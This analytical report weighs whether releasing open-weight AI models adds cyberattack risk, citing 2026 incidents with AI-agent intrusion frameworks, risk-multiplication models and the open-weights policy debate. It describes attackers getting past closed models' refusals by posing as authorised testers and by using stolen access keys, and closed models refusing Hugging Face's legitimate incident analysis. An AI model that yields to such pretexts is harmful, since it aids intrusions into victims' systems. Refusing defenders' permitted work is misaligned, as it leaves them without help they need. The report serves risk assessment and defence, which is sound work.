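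The group's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. That many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,190 with Claude Opus, at the prices AISI used for its range tests and with a similar mix of tokens. A state could afford either, but the difference would matter a lot to a criminal attacking hundreds of companies, most of which would yield nothing.

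In November the FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX servers that attackers controlled. It explained that DeepSeek's Flash models were capable and fairly cheap, and showed a "lack of observable guardrails" when attackers presented the work as testing (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, 2026). TeamT5 had given nearly the same reasons in August. It reported that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since handing routine work to AI, and that it had not yet seen an attack using the stronger Kimi K3, which it thought too expensive for them.

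None of this establishes that attackers needed the weights. DeepSeek's hosted service, like its downloadable files, has a low price and weak refusals, and in the cases where investigators reported how attackers reached the model, the attackers paid for a service. The accounts of the Cairn operations name the models but not the machines they ran on. The closest case to attackers running a private model is a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, which the Russian security company Kaspersky described in November. Kaspersky said the language model was on the attackers' own server but didn't name the model, and the description may refer only to the harness that called it.

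Some attackers also keep their names out of logs by stealing other people's access keys for AI models. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents stealing such keys and using them to pay for further thefts, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The service still receives the requests, but under the name of the key's owner. An attacker who can get cheap, anonymous access this way has less reason to rent accelerators and install a model.

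Published weights would matter more if the hosted services became stricter. If DeepSeek began to refuse attackers' requests, they could move to another company that offers the same model, or run it themselves. With a closed model, they would have to start again with a different one.

### Black October

Some security specialists called October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious flaws and break-ins became public that month. The events were very different, and AI's role in them ranges from well documented to unknown.

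| Event | AI's role | Open-weight model's role |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in the web programming language PHP | Researchers used AI to develop an exploit, which led to emergency fixes | None reported |
| Critical flaws in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code | Not known | Not known |
| Microsoft's largest update, with fixes for more than 1,400 flaws | Claude apparently helped to find many of them | None reported |
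| Break-ins at about 100 companies | Agents carried out the attacks | DeepSeek, together with the closed Claude Code |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup and its customers | Attackers used ARTEX | Model not named |
| Vapor Panda's campaign | Attackers used ARTEX | Mainly DeepSeek |
| Theft from users of the coding platform OpenCode | An autonomous agent attacked, according to the founder | Model not named |
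| Failure of refrigeration in French supermarkets | Speculation only | Asserted without evidence |
| Theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | Not known | Not known |

Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* gives the fullest account of the PHP flaws. They mattered because PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose programming language outsiders can identify. Several researchers had worked out an attack with the help of AI. A team led by an OpenAI initiative developed the fixes, which came out on 21 October, and the US National Security Agency urged website owners to install them at once or take their sites offline. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, then reported millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. The people who first found the flaws were apparently trying to get them fixed, so the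 episode is evidence of what AI can discover and how quickly attackers respond to an announcement, but not evidence that an open-weight model caused any of it.

Microsoft's update similarly made more work for the company and gave its customers more fixes to install, but fixing 1,400 flaws made its products safer. Google's researchers estimate that AI doubled the monthly number of published vulnerabilities during 2026. That number rises when defenders search harder, so it doesn't measure harm.

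iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, tried to enter the systems of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that the group had compromised, though several outlets reported that the attackers had gained access to all of them. Attackers also used the ARTEX harness in separate attacks in South Korea. One combined it with Claude Code and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 bank customers.

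The supermarket case shows how an open model can be blamed without evidence. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Iran had used "a Chinese model" to knock out the refrigeration. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) notes that he offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied the claim. Researchers at the security company Claroty built working exploits for the same refrigeration systems with AI help in 28 minutes, for about $6. That makes it plausible that an attacker used AI, but it doesn't make it likely that the model was Chinese or open.

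NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) carries a headline in which the FBI blames North Korea for the $6 billion Binance theft, the largest loss of the month. North Korean groups were stealing cryptocurrency long before capable open-weight models existed, so we can learn little about AI from the theft unless investigators find traces of a model.

### Faster attacks or a new kind of attack

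These events tested Nathan Lambert's earlier judgement that an accidental release of the Mythos Preview weights in April would have accelerated attacks but not caused a step change. Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine", citing the apparent calm in the month or so after the GLM-5.3 weights came out. He added that people who warned about open weights had made a falsifiable prediction that current models would cripple computer systems in ways never seen before, and that they seemed likely to be wrong.

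On 30 October Lambert withdrew part of this. Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word, and expected a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. Lambert also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse. But Lambert still expected people to muddle through, took the reports of overworked emergency responders as evidence that the system was working, and set aside the cryptocurrency thefts because that industry has always suffered them. Lambert distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down.

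Several security specialists describe the change much as Lambert does. *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (Elze, April 2026) argues that most organisations are breached through stolen passwords, deceptive emails and old, unfixed flaws, and that Mythos would speed up a trend that already favoured attackers. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Google's Rohit Nambiar called an October campaign "a warning shot" from unskilled attackers, but had seen no evidence of attacks that ran without any human direction. Unit 42's finding that attacks have grown in volume but not in complexity is consistent with this view.

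The weak part of Lambert's original argument is its reliance on a month of apparent calm, because investigators take time to find an attack and longer to publish their findings. Attackers had already carried out the 25 Cairn operations when Lambert wrote, but Unit 42 didn't report them until November, the same month Amazon described another Cairn campaign that had begun on 8 September. A month without public evidence was about what one would expect even if attacks were rising fast.

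Amazon's case is also the best evidence that AI can do more than repeat old attacks more often. A Chinese-linked attacker gave Cairn's agents a list of university addresses and a goal. The agents failed for most of a day, then found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and used it to get into a server. They went from examining the program to being able to write files on the server in about 11 minutes. Amazon didn't name the model. A little-known application like this one is a much easier target than a browser, but someone with no skill at finding unknown flaws could apparently have obtained this one by running the agents and waiting.

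OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by the Center for AI Safety that he no longer expected people to be able to patch every bug and thought the whole approach to defence would have to change. Saxe had expected private open-weight agents to transform criminal hacking during 2026. The direction of that forecast looks right so far, although no one has shown that the agents in the documented cases were private.

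It is hard to tell an acceleration from a step change without agreeing in advance how large an increase counts as a step change. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. If growth continued at that pace for half a year, it would be worrying even if "acceleration" were technically the correct term. But one company's count can also jump because its analysts have learned to recognize a new harness.

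The timing doesn't isolate the effect of GLM-5.3 either, because ARTEX appeared in July, the GLM-5.3 weights in late August, and the surge in reported attacks in October. Where investigators named an open-weight model, it was DeepSeek or the older GLM-5.2, both of which scored zero on the Anthropic test where GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview succeeded. (The DeepSeek model in that test was V4.1 Flash, while the attackers mostly used earlier versions.) This is evidence against the fear that Mythos-level skill in open weights would be the turning point. The record also barely tests Lambert's claim about an open Mythos, since the traced attacks didn't need a model of that class.

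The case against open release would be stronger if investigators recovered a strong open-weight model from the attackers' own machines in a series of attacks, especially if those attackers had earlier lost access to closed services or had never managed such attacks before. It would be stronger still if attackers began frequently exploiting new flaws in major software soon after a release, or if attacks disabled hospitals, power or payments for long periods. The evidence would favor Lambert's side if attacks rose at a similar rate before and after each release, continued to rely on old weaknesses, and still used whichever hosted service was cheapest, open or closed.

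If DeepSeek tightened the safeguards on its own service, the change would be a natural experiment that could separate the effect of publishing the weights from the effect of lax services. If attackers moved the same model to other hosts or private machines and continued at the same pace, that would suggest that publishing the weights had mattered. If they switched to stolen keys for closed models, or their attacks declined, that would suggest that most of what investigators recorded in 2026 resulted from how one company ran its service.

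## Estimates of the risk a release adds

Records of attacks show some of what people did with open-weight models in 2026. The added risk also depends on what the same people would have done without the models, which nobody can observe, so researchers have to estimate it. In 2024 researchers did this qualitatively, using a checklist for one kind of attack. Later work multiplied numerical estimates of how many attacks occur, how often they succeed and what they cost.

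### The verdicts of 2024

Kapoor and colleagues based their six steps on threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. They tried the steps on one cyber threat, the automated discovery of vulnerabilities, as it stood in February 2024.

| Step | Their answer in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups and states could search for flaws automatically |
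| Risk without open models | Already substantial, since an attacker needs only one flaw and free search tools had existed for years |
| Defences without open models | Layers of protection, defenders' own use of the same tools, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model |
| Ease of defending | Models could improve testing and monitoring, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
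| Assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence doesn't shift dramatically |

They concluded that the added risk was low at the time. This conclusion didn't cover writing malicious software, which they thought needed a separate analysis. When they applied the same six steps to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable added risk, because open image models had already caused documented harm.

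NTIA applied the same standard later that year and called the added cyber risk unclear. It expected the risk to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill, and thought open models might help attackers most in the near term by writing deceptive messages. Attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so open models might only continue the trend. NTIA also doubted that hackers would want to spend time working open models into their methods.

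Several groups adopted free harnesses within weeks of one another in 2026, so the doubt about hackers' willingness no longer holds. The 2024 finding that nobody had succeeded with an open model is out of date for exploitation, because the Cairn attackers that Unit 42 followed broke in with open-weight models, though through familiar weaknesses. It may still be true that no confirmed criminal case involves an open-weight model discovering a new flaw. Amazon didn't name the model that found one in its case, and GLM-5.3 has found one, but for Anthropic's researchers.

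NTIA's point about variation holds up well. Its suggestion of a continuing trend does too, and is consistent with Unit 42's findings. Its guess about deceptive messages is hard to check, because a message written with a private model contains little evidence of the model used.

Kapoor and colleagues assumed in 2024 that defenders would have better tools than attackers. That was true of organisations with access to Mythos Preview, but not of Hugging Face, whose work was blocked by closed models after the July break-in. Kapoor and colleagues also pointed out that a company running a closed model can't easily tell a legitimate search for flaws from a malicious one. This is still true, but by late 2026 several companies had responded by blocking both, which makes closed models less useful to attackers than the 2024 analysis assumed.

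The method has held up better than the conclusions reached with it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review by a large panel of experts, described broad agreement by January 2025 that the risks of openness should be judged by what a release adds. Few measurements have followed. Tse and colleagues noted in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the size of the added risk as unknown.

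### Multiplying an attack into dollars

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The project was led by SaferAI, a research organisation. Each model has the same four factors:

*annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

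To estimate an attack's chance of success, they split it into steps, using a catalogue of 14 attacker objectives from the research organisation MITRE. They assumed that an attack fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success, given success in the step before.

Their most detailed example is a gang of about ten experienced criminals who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware and without AI. They gave the gang a 65% chance of moving through the network once inside, 90% of collecting the data, 90% of staying in contact with its malicious software, and 80% of encrypting the files and disrupting recovery. Those four steps alone multiply to 42%, and the remaining steps bring the total down to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, roughly four-fifths of it for recovery and the rest for the average ransom.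 With ten such gangs making 200 attempts each:

*10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year*

As a check, they scaled the gangs' income up to the whole ransomware trade and got about $600 million a year in ransoms, reasonably close to the $813 million that the company Chainalysis counted for 2024.

No comparable records exist for attackers with AI, so Murray and colleagues relied on expert judgement tied to two skill tests. They asked, in effect, how likely each step was to succeed if the attacker had an AI that could solve a particular test task. Nine security experts answered for the ransomware example in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five experts with different backgrounds. A program then drew values at random from the estimates, multiplied them, and repeated this many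 times to produce a range for the total.

AI at the level of autumn 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in invoice fraud by amateurs. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage. Estimated harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI estimates, which lowered the averages, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders any attackers.

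The ranges are very wide. For the ransomware example with the AI of 2025, the simulated experts' estimates put annual harm between $9 million and $1.7 billion, with the most likely value near $103 million. Human experts expected much larger increases from AI in the same example, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups roughly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If the same is true of the other eight scenarios, their totals are too low, but no human panel has checked them. The human experts weren't fully consistent either. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value.

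Multiplying the factors compounds such errors. If each of the four factors is 50% too high, the product is about five times the correct value (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1). Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and present them as a way for experts to find where they disagree. They also left out how defenders would respond because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster.

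For open weights, a more important omission is the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to an AI. The risk model assumes that attackers can use all of an AI's abilities, either by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by altering an open model. Its estimate of harm is therefore the same whether or not a developer publishes the weights. It estimates how much AI adds to cybercrime, but can't by itself estimate how much more a release adds. Murray and colleagues note that including the probability of unrestricted access as a fifth factor would fix this. They left it out because safeguards at the time were easy enough to defeat that determined attackers could reach most abilities anyway.

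### One release, several baselines

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect of including access. Every successful attack costs $100,000, and attackers have either no AI, the open-weight models released so far, or a new and better open-weight model.

| What attackers use | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 50 | 2% | $10 million |
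| Earlier open-weight models | 100 | 100 | 3% | $30 million |
| The new open-weight model | 120 | 125 | 4% | $60 million |

Compared with the earlier models, the new one brings in 20% more attackers, lets each make 25% more attempts, and raises each attempt's chance of success by a third. Together, these modest increases double the harm.

Now suppose that a closed model as capable as the new one already exists, and that its safeguards stop four in five attackers. The rest do as much harm with it as they would with the new open-weight model. If the blocked attackers work without AI, annual harm before the release is 0.2 × $60 million + 0.8 × $10 million = $20 million. If they use earlier open-weight models instead, it is $36 million.

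| Baseline | Harm without the release | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $10 million | $50 million |
| Closed model only | $20 million | $40 million |
| Earlier open-weight models only | $30 million | $30 million |
| Closed and earlier open-weight models | $36 million | $24 million |

The highest estimate is more than twice the lowest, even though the release is the same in every row. The last row is the right one for a decision about this release, because attackers can choose among everything available. A comparison with no AI attributes to the new model harm that older models were already causing. Ignoring the closed model also overstates the added risk, but by less.

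The result depends heavily on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If *a* is the share of attackers who get past them, and the rest use earlier open-weight models, then:

*added risk = (1 − a) × ($60 million − $30 million)*

This gives $24 million at *a* = 0.2, $15 million at 0.5, and $3 million at 0.9. If everyone gets past the safeguards, as Murray and colleagues in effect assumed, publishing the weights adds no risk. A disagreement about safeguards can therefore change the estimate as much as a disagreement about the model's skill.

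The refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded suggest that *a* is now well below 1 for people with ordinary accounts, at least those who don't try hard to get around the safeguards. For a state agency with skilled staff and stolen access keys, *a* may be much higher. An estimate that uses one average value of *a* for everyone will overstate what the release adds for the state agency and understate it for the amateur.

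Tse and colleagues' framework, which staff at Z.ai helped to write, deals with only part of this problem. It rightly treats the added risk as minimal if a model merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible. But it sets the amount of testing by comparing the model with the best closed ones, so a release well below that level needs only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation. In the example, a model slightly weaker than the new one would fall below the closed frontier but could still add most of the $24 million, because most attackers can't use the closed model. The framework does call elsewhere for stricter capability limits on open models for this reason. A company that publishes models just behind the frontier has an obvious interest in the lighter rule.

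Two further changes to the example could outweigh all of this. If defenders used the new model to find and fix flaws, and so cut attackers' chance of success from 4% to 2%, annual harm would be $30 million, less than before the release. But if the release created a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack costing $50 billion, that alone would add $50 million to expected annual harm, and counting ordinary ransomware cases would not reveal this added risk. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extreme events poorly.

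### Ten releases of 10% each

Suppose each new open-weight model raises annual harm by 10% over the one before. An assessor who compares every model only with its predecessor will report a small increase each time. After ten releases, annual harm will have grown by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. If it started at $30 million, it will have reached about $78 million, but no single assessment will show the full increase of about $48 million.

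Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of accumulation in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Tse and colleagues repeat the warning. A developer could respond by comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date, say the start of 2026, as well as with the latest models. The comparison with the latest models suits a decision about a single release, since withholding the tenth model prevents only the last step, about $7 million a year, because the first nine are already public. A government deciding whether to allow releases of this kind at all should use the fixed date and look at the whole $48 million.

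Someone would also have to track the total risk across releases, and ten releases might come from six companies in three countries. Companies often don't add up even their own risks. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers' safety policies tend to set separate limits for each type of risk and say little about how to combine them. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release, but they don't propose a limit on the total.

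Better defences could offset this compounding. If they cut harm by 9% between one release and the next, they would almost cancel the 10% that each release adds (1.1 × 0.91 ≈ 1.0), and harm after ten releases would be about where it started. Whether defences improve that fast is an empirical question, which an assessor can't answer by looking only at models.

### "Someone else would have released it"

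Developers can argue that withholding a model achieves little because a rival will soon publish something similar. This argument can be tested because it depends partly on when the rival's model would appear. If the release in the example adds $24 million a year, but an equally good model would have appeared six weeks later anyway, the release adds only about $2.8 million in total, compared with the full $24 million if the rival had taken a year.

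GLM-5.2 fits the reply well. It was the most cyber-capable open-weight model that AISI had tested by July 2026, but the weights of the stronger Kimi K3 came out only about six weeks after GLM-5.2's. Judged by cyber capability alone, Z.ai's decision to release the weights made this level of ability openly available at most about six weeks earlier.

Attackers don't choose models on capability alone, however. The Cairn attackers used GLM-5.2 in about half of their operations even though Kimi K3 was already available, and TeamT5 thought K3 too expensive for the groups it followed. A stronger model that costs too much to run isn't a full substitute for a cheaper one, so the six weeks may understate what the GLM-5.2 release added. The Cairn attackers used DeepSeek's models in the rest of their operations, and might have used them for every operation without GLM-5.2.

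The reply that substitutes exist is weaker for GLM-5.3. None of the other open-weight models in Anthropic's internal test matched its few successes at taking full control of a program. By November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro came close to GLM-5.3 on the risky requests in Saebo and colleagues' study, so other models could do some of the same tasks, but perhaps not the hardest ones. By the autumn, several other Chinese companies had become more cautious about what they released. If Z.ai had withheld the weights in August, the most demanding skills might have taken months longer to reach the public.

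Even where the dates support it, the reply counts only against restraint by one company acting alone. If five companies would each publish a similar model in the same quarter, each can truthfully claim that its own release adds almost nothing. But the five releases together cause the whole increase in risk, and an agreement among the companies to wait would prevent it for as long as they kept to it. The reply is therefore not an argument against a rule that binds all of them, though no government can currently impose such a rule on developers in both the United States and China.

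### What defenders can do with the lag

The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured gives defenders time to prepare. That time helps only if they get access to the closed model, find the flaws, fix them, and persuade users to install the fixes before an open-weight model catches up.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders wait one month for access to a new closed model, spend two months finding flaws, and need one more month to publish fixes. From then on, half of the machines still vulnerable get the fixes each month. The table gives the share of machines still vulnerable when an open-weight model of equal skill arrives. Its last column assumes defenders wait three months for access instead of one.

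| Lag | Access after one month | Access after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 100% | 100% |
| 5 months | 50% | 100% |
| 7 months | 12.5% | 50% |

If defenders get access quickly, a lag at the top of AISI's range gives them time to protect seven machines in eight, while a lag at the bottom doesn't give them time to protect any. Defenders spend the first four months on work that protects nobody until it is finished, so all the protection comes in the months after that. A two-month delay in vetting defenders therefore reduces protection by exactly as much as shortening the lag by two months. Defenders who never get access benefit from the lag only if somebody else fixes the software they use.

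The GLM-5.3 weights came out in late August 2026, about four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. Mozilla, which had early access and a browser that updates itself, used that time well. The emergency fixes for PHP came out only in October, almost two months after the weights. Large parts of the internet run on software that is more like PHP than Firefox, because each website's owner has to install the update.

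The calculation is also too favorable to defenders in one respect, because it treats machines as safe until an open-weight model matches the closed one that found the flaws. A weaker model may be enough to exploit a flaw during the patch gap. Machines that haven't yet installed a fix are then exposed during the preparation time, and the more flaws defenders fix at once, the more ways there are to attack those machines.

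## Whether open weights help attackers or defenders more

A release lowers the risk of cyberattacks if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do. Supporters of open weights argue that attackers already have capable models and ignore usage policies, so defenders need similarly capable models to search their own code for flaws, test their own networks and trace intrusions. Much of this work involves passwords, customer records or unreleased code that an organisation can't safely send to a supplier. Some of it looks just like an attack, so a closed model may refuse to help. An organisation with its own copy of an open-weight model avoids both problems and can retrain the model for its own systems.

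These are good reasons to expect defenders to benefit, but an attacker who downloads the same weights gets the same privacy, freedom to adapt the model and lack of refusals. To conclude that defenders benefit more, we would also need evidence that they can make better use of these advantages.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Supporters of open weights often cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the intrusion to 9–13 July and reports that OpenAI's models were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of exploit building. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that language models that sort the company's security alerts helped detect the attack. At that point, the company didn't know whose agents had attacked it. Most of the actions in its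 log had failed, so its staff had to work out which ones mattered.

Two closed models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused a large part of this analysis. With GLM-5.2, staff took only hours to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They ran the model in-house, so they did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company's systems.

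The episode shows that defenders have a real need for open-weight models. In an emergency, closed models blocked a competent company's legitimate work, so it used an open-weight model instead. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but OpenAI, whose products compete with those models, confirms that the reconstruction with open models had begun before the two companies made contact.

One case can't establish how often this happens, and Hugging Face is an unusual victim, with specialist staff and powerful hardware that a school or small hospital would lack. Open weights also played no known part in the attack, so the case can't show whether they help defenders more than attackers. The benefit to defenders, like the added risk from attackers, depends on what else they could use. Reading a log takes less offensive skill than building an exploit, and GLM-5.2 did it well enough despite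 scoring zero on Anthropic's internal test of taking full control of a program. The case therefore supports keeping a good general model available to defenders, but gives little support for publishing one as skilled at exploitation as GLM-5.3.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

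Safeguards can also let attackers through. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker, who claimed to be doing authorised testing, eventually got every request through. Refusal rates from late 2026 show that closed models have since become much stricter. But stricter safeguards still face the problem Uren identifies, which is that criminal hacking and legitimate security work look the same unless one knows the user's intent. A filter based only on the request will therefore either block some defenders or let some attackers through.

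### The open letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reports that Microsoft led the effort and interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent US restrictions. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August.

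The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that open models let many separate teams find and fix flaws. They add that intruders can breach closed models too, that outsiders may not notice when closed models fail, and that relying on a few suppliers creates single points of failure. They also cite the success of open-source software, though weights are much harder to read and correct than source code.

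Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days later. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. But he considered open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones, because the developer loses control of them.

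Amodei also rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. The signatories had argued only that defenders gain from broad access. They didn't compare that gain with what attackers get, which is the main weakness of their letter. Amodei's example came from biology, where he fears that someone could quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years. The example doesn't transfer directly to software, because a developer can sometimes write and distribute a fix within days.

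He proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which signed the letter, sell chips that can run open-weight models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers for the same purpose, and Meta and Mistral publish models of their own. OpenAI also signed, though it mainly sells closed models. Fortune (2026) questioned whether such support was genuine, and reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman was keen on "access" but would not explicitly oppose a ban on Chinese models. Within a month of the letter, Brockman warned that open-weight models would accelerate cyber threats. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto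 Networks, which sell protection against cyberattacks, also signed, and their researchers later documented attacks that used open-weight models.

Anthropic, which competes with cheaper open models, had filed confidentially at the start of June to go public, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. A ban on open models would have helped its business, so Amodei's opposition to one counts somewhat in his favour. Mandatory testing could still burden open developers more than closed ones, because a tester has to consider what others could do with published weights, whereas a closed developer can point to its outer safeguards. The extra burden reflects both a real difference in risk and Anthropic's interest.

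Amodei wants testing, rather than assumption, to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. The answer depends partly on how well a model finds and exploits flaws, which a test before release can measure. But it also depends on how quickly hospitals install updates, and testing the model doesn't show that.

### One flaw against many

Better tools don't always favour attackers, even though an attacker needs only one usable flaw and a defender has to find and fix them all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that further investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when both invest little, and the defender when both invest a lot. This is because a fixed program has a finite number of flaws, so a thorough enough defender can find them all.

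A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with the same probability *p*, independently of each other. Defenders fix everything they find. Attackers can then use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders miss it, so:

*chance that attackers have a usable flaw = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10*

On a machine whose owner never installs fixes, the defenders' work makes no difference, and the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

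| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Updated machine at risk | Never-updated machine at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 9% | Almost 100% |

Giving everyone a better model raises *p* for both attackers and defenders. On machines that receive updates, security gets worse at first and then much better, while on machines that never receive them, it only gets worse.

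Nobody knows where real software falls in this table. Mozilla fixed many more flaws in Firefox once it had a stronger model, which suggests that even a well-maintained browser had been far from the bottom row. Defenders also never finish fixing flaws, because new code brings new ones. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the expert review, warns that AI coding assistants can add to them.

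The calculation leaves out one advantage that defenders have. Two parties who run the same model on the same program will probably find many of the same flaws, so a software maker can use an open-weight model to find flaws that attackers are likely to find with it, and fix them before the program ships. Makers can do the same with closed models, so this advantage comes mostly from AI in general. Open weights help makers who can't send their source code to a supplier or can't afford the closed model. Attackers can also read the source code of open-source programs, so the maintainers' only advantage there is that they can act first.

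Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. According to the same update to the expert review, attackers usually need several steps, and defenders have a chance to detect each one. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in live contests in which each team attacked others while defending its own systems. When defenders had to keep their services running, the study found no statistically significant difference between their success and attackers' success at gaining initial access, which it called near-parity. This result does not establish that the two were equal, and every system in the contest had an active defender, which many real systems lack.

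### Fixes that arrive late or never

In the first month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access to Mythos Preview, its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, but fixes lagged. By 22 May, the maintainers of open-source projects had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance gives a lower rate, 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, apparently because it also counts less serious flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic had withheld the details outsiders needed to judge its data.

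Some of this delay occurred because Anthropic was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally have before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Companies working on their own code did better, using a generally available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

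*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical model of flaws waiting for repair, treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. It concludes that defenders must improve at both to stay ahead of attackers who use AI. Publishing a language model's weights helps with discovery, and the model can also draft fixes. But when volunteers have too little time to check those fixes, another model that finds flaws may only lengthen the queue. A closed model may do the same, but attackers can't freely use it while the queue clears.

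A security fix protects only those who install it. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. They call businesses that lag behind on such measures "trailing-edge organizations" and argue that many have survived because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. AI lowers the cost of each attack, so a small firm with little to steal can become a worthwhile target. The October break-ins at about 100 companies, which cost roughly $50 each to carry out, fit this prediction.

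Slow software updating would be dangerous even if every model were closed, but open weights increase the danger by giving attackers cheap models that no outsider monitors and no supplier can take away. A small firm could in principle use the same models to defend itself, but one that lacks the staff to install updates probably also lacks the staff to run a model. Any benefit therefore has to reach it through a security supplier or software that updates itself. Some old equipment no longer receives updates at all, so its owners have to isolate or replace it.

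The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI tools lack standard methods of quality assurance, which makes them hard to adopt for hospitals, power companies and others that need reliability. This further delays these organisations, while attackers can tolerate a tool that often fails.

### Early access for vetted defenders

Project Glasswing tries to avoid helping attackers and defenders at the same time. In the invented example, if each side finds half of the flaws, an updated machine has a 94% chance of being at risk. An open release that let both sides find 90% of the flaws would lower this to 61%. Giving the model only to defenders, who would then find 90%, would lower it to 40%, as long as attackers still found only half.

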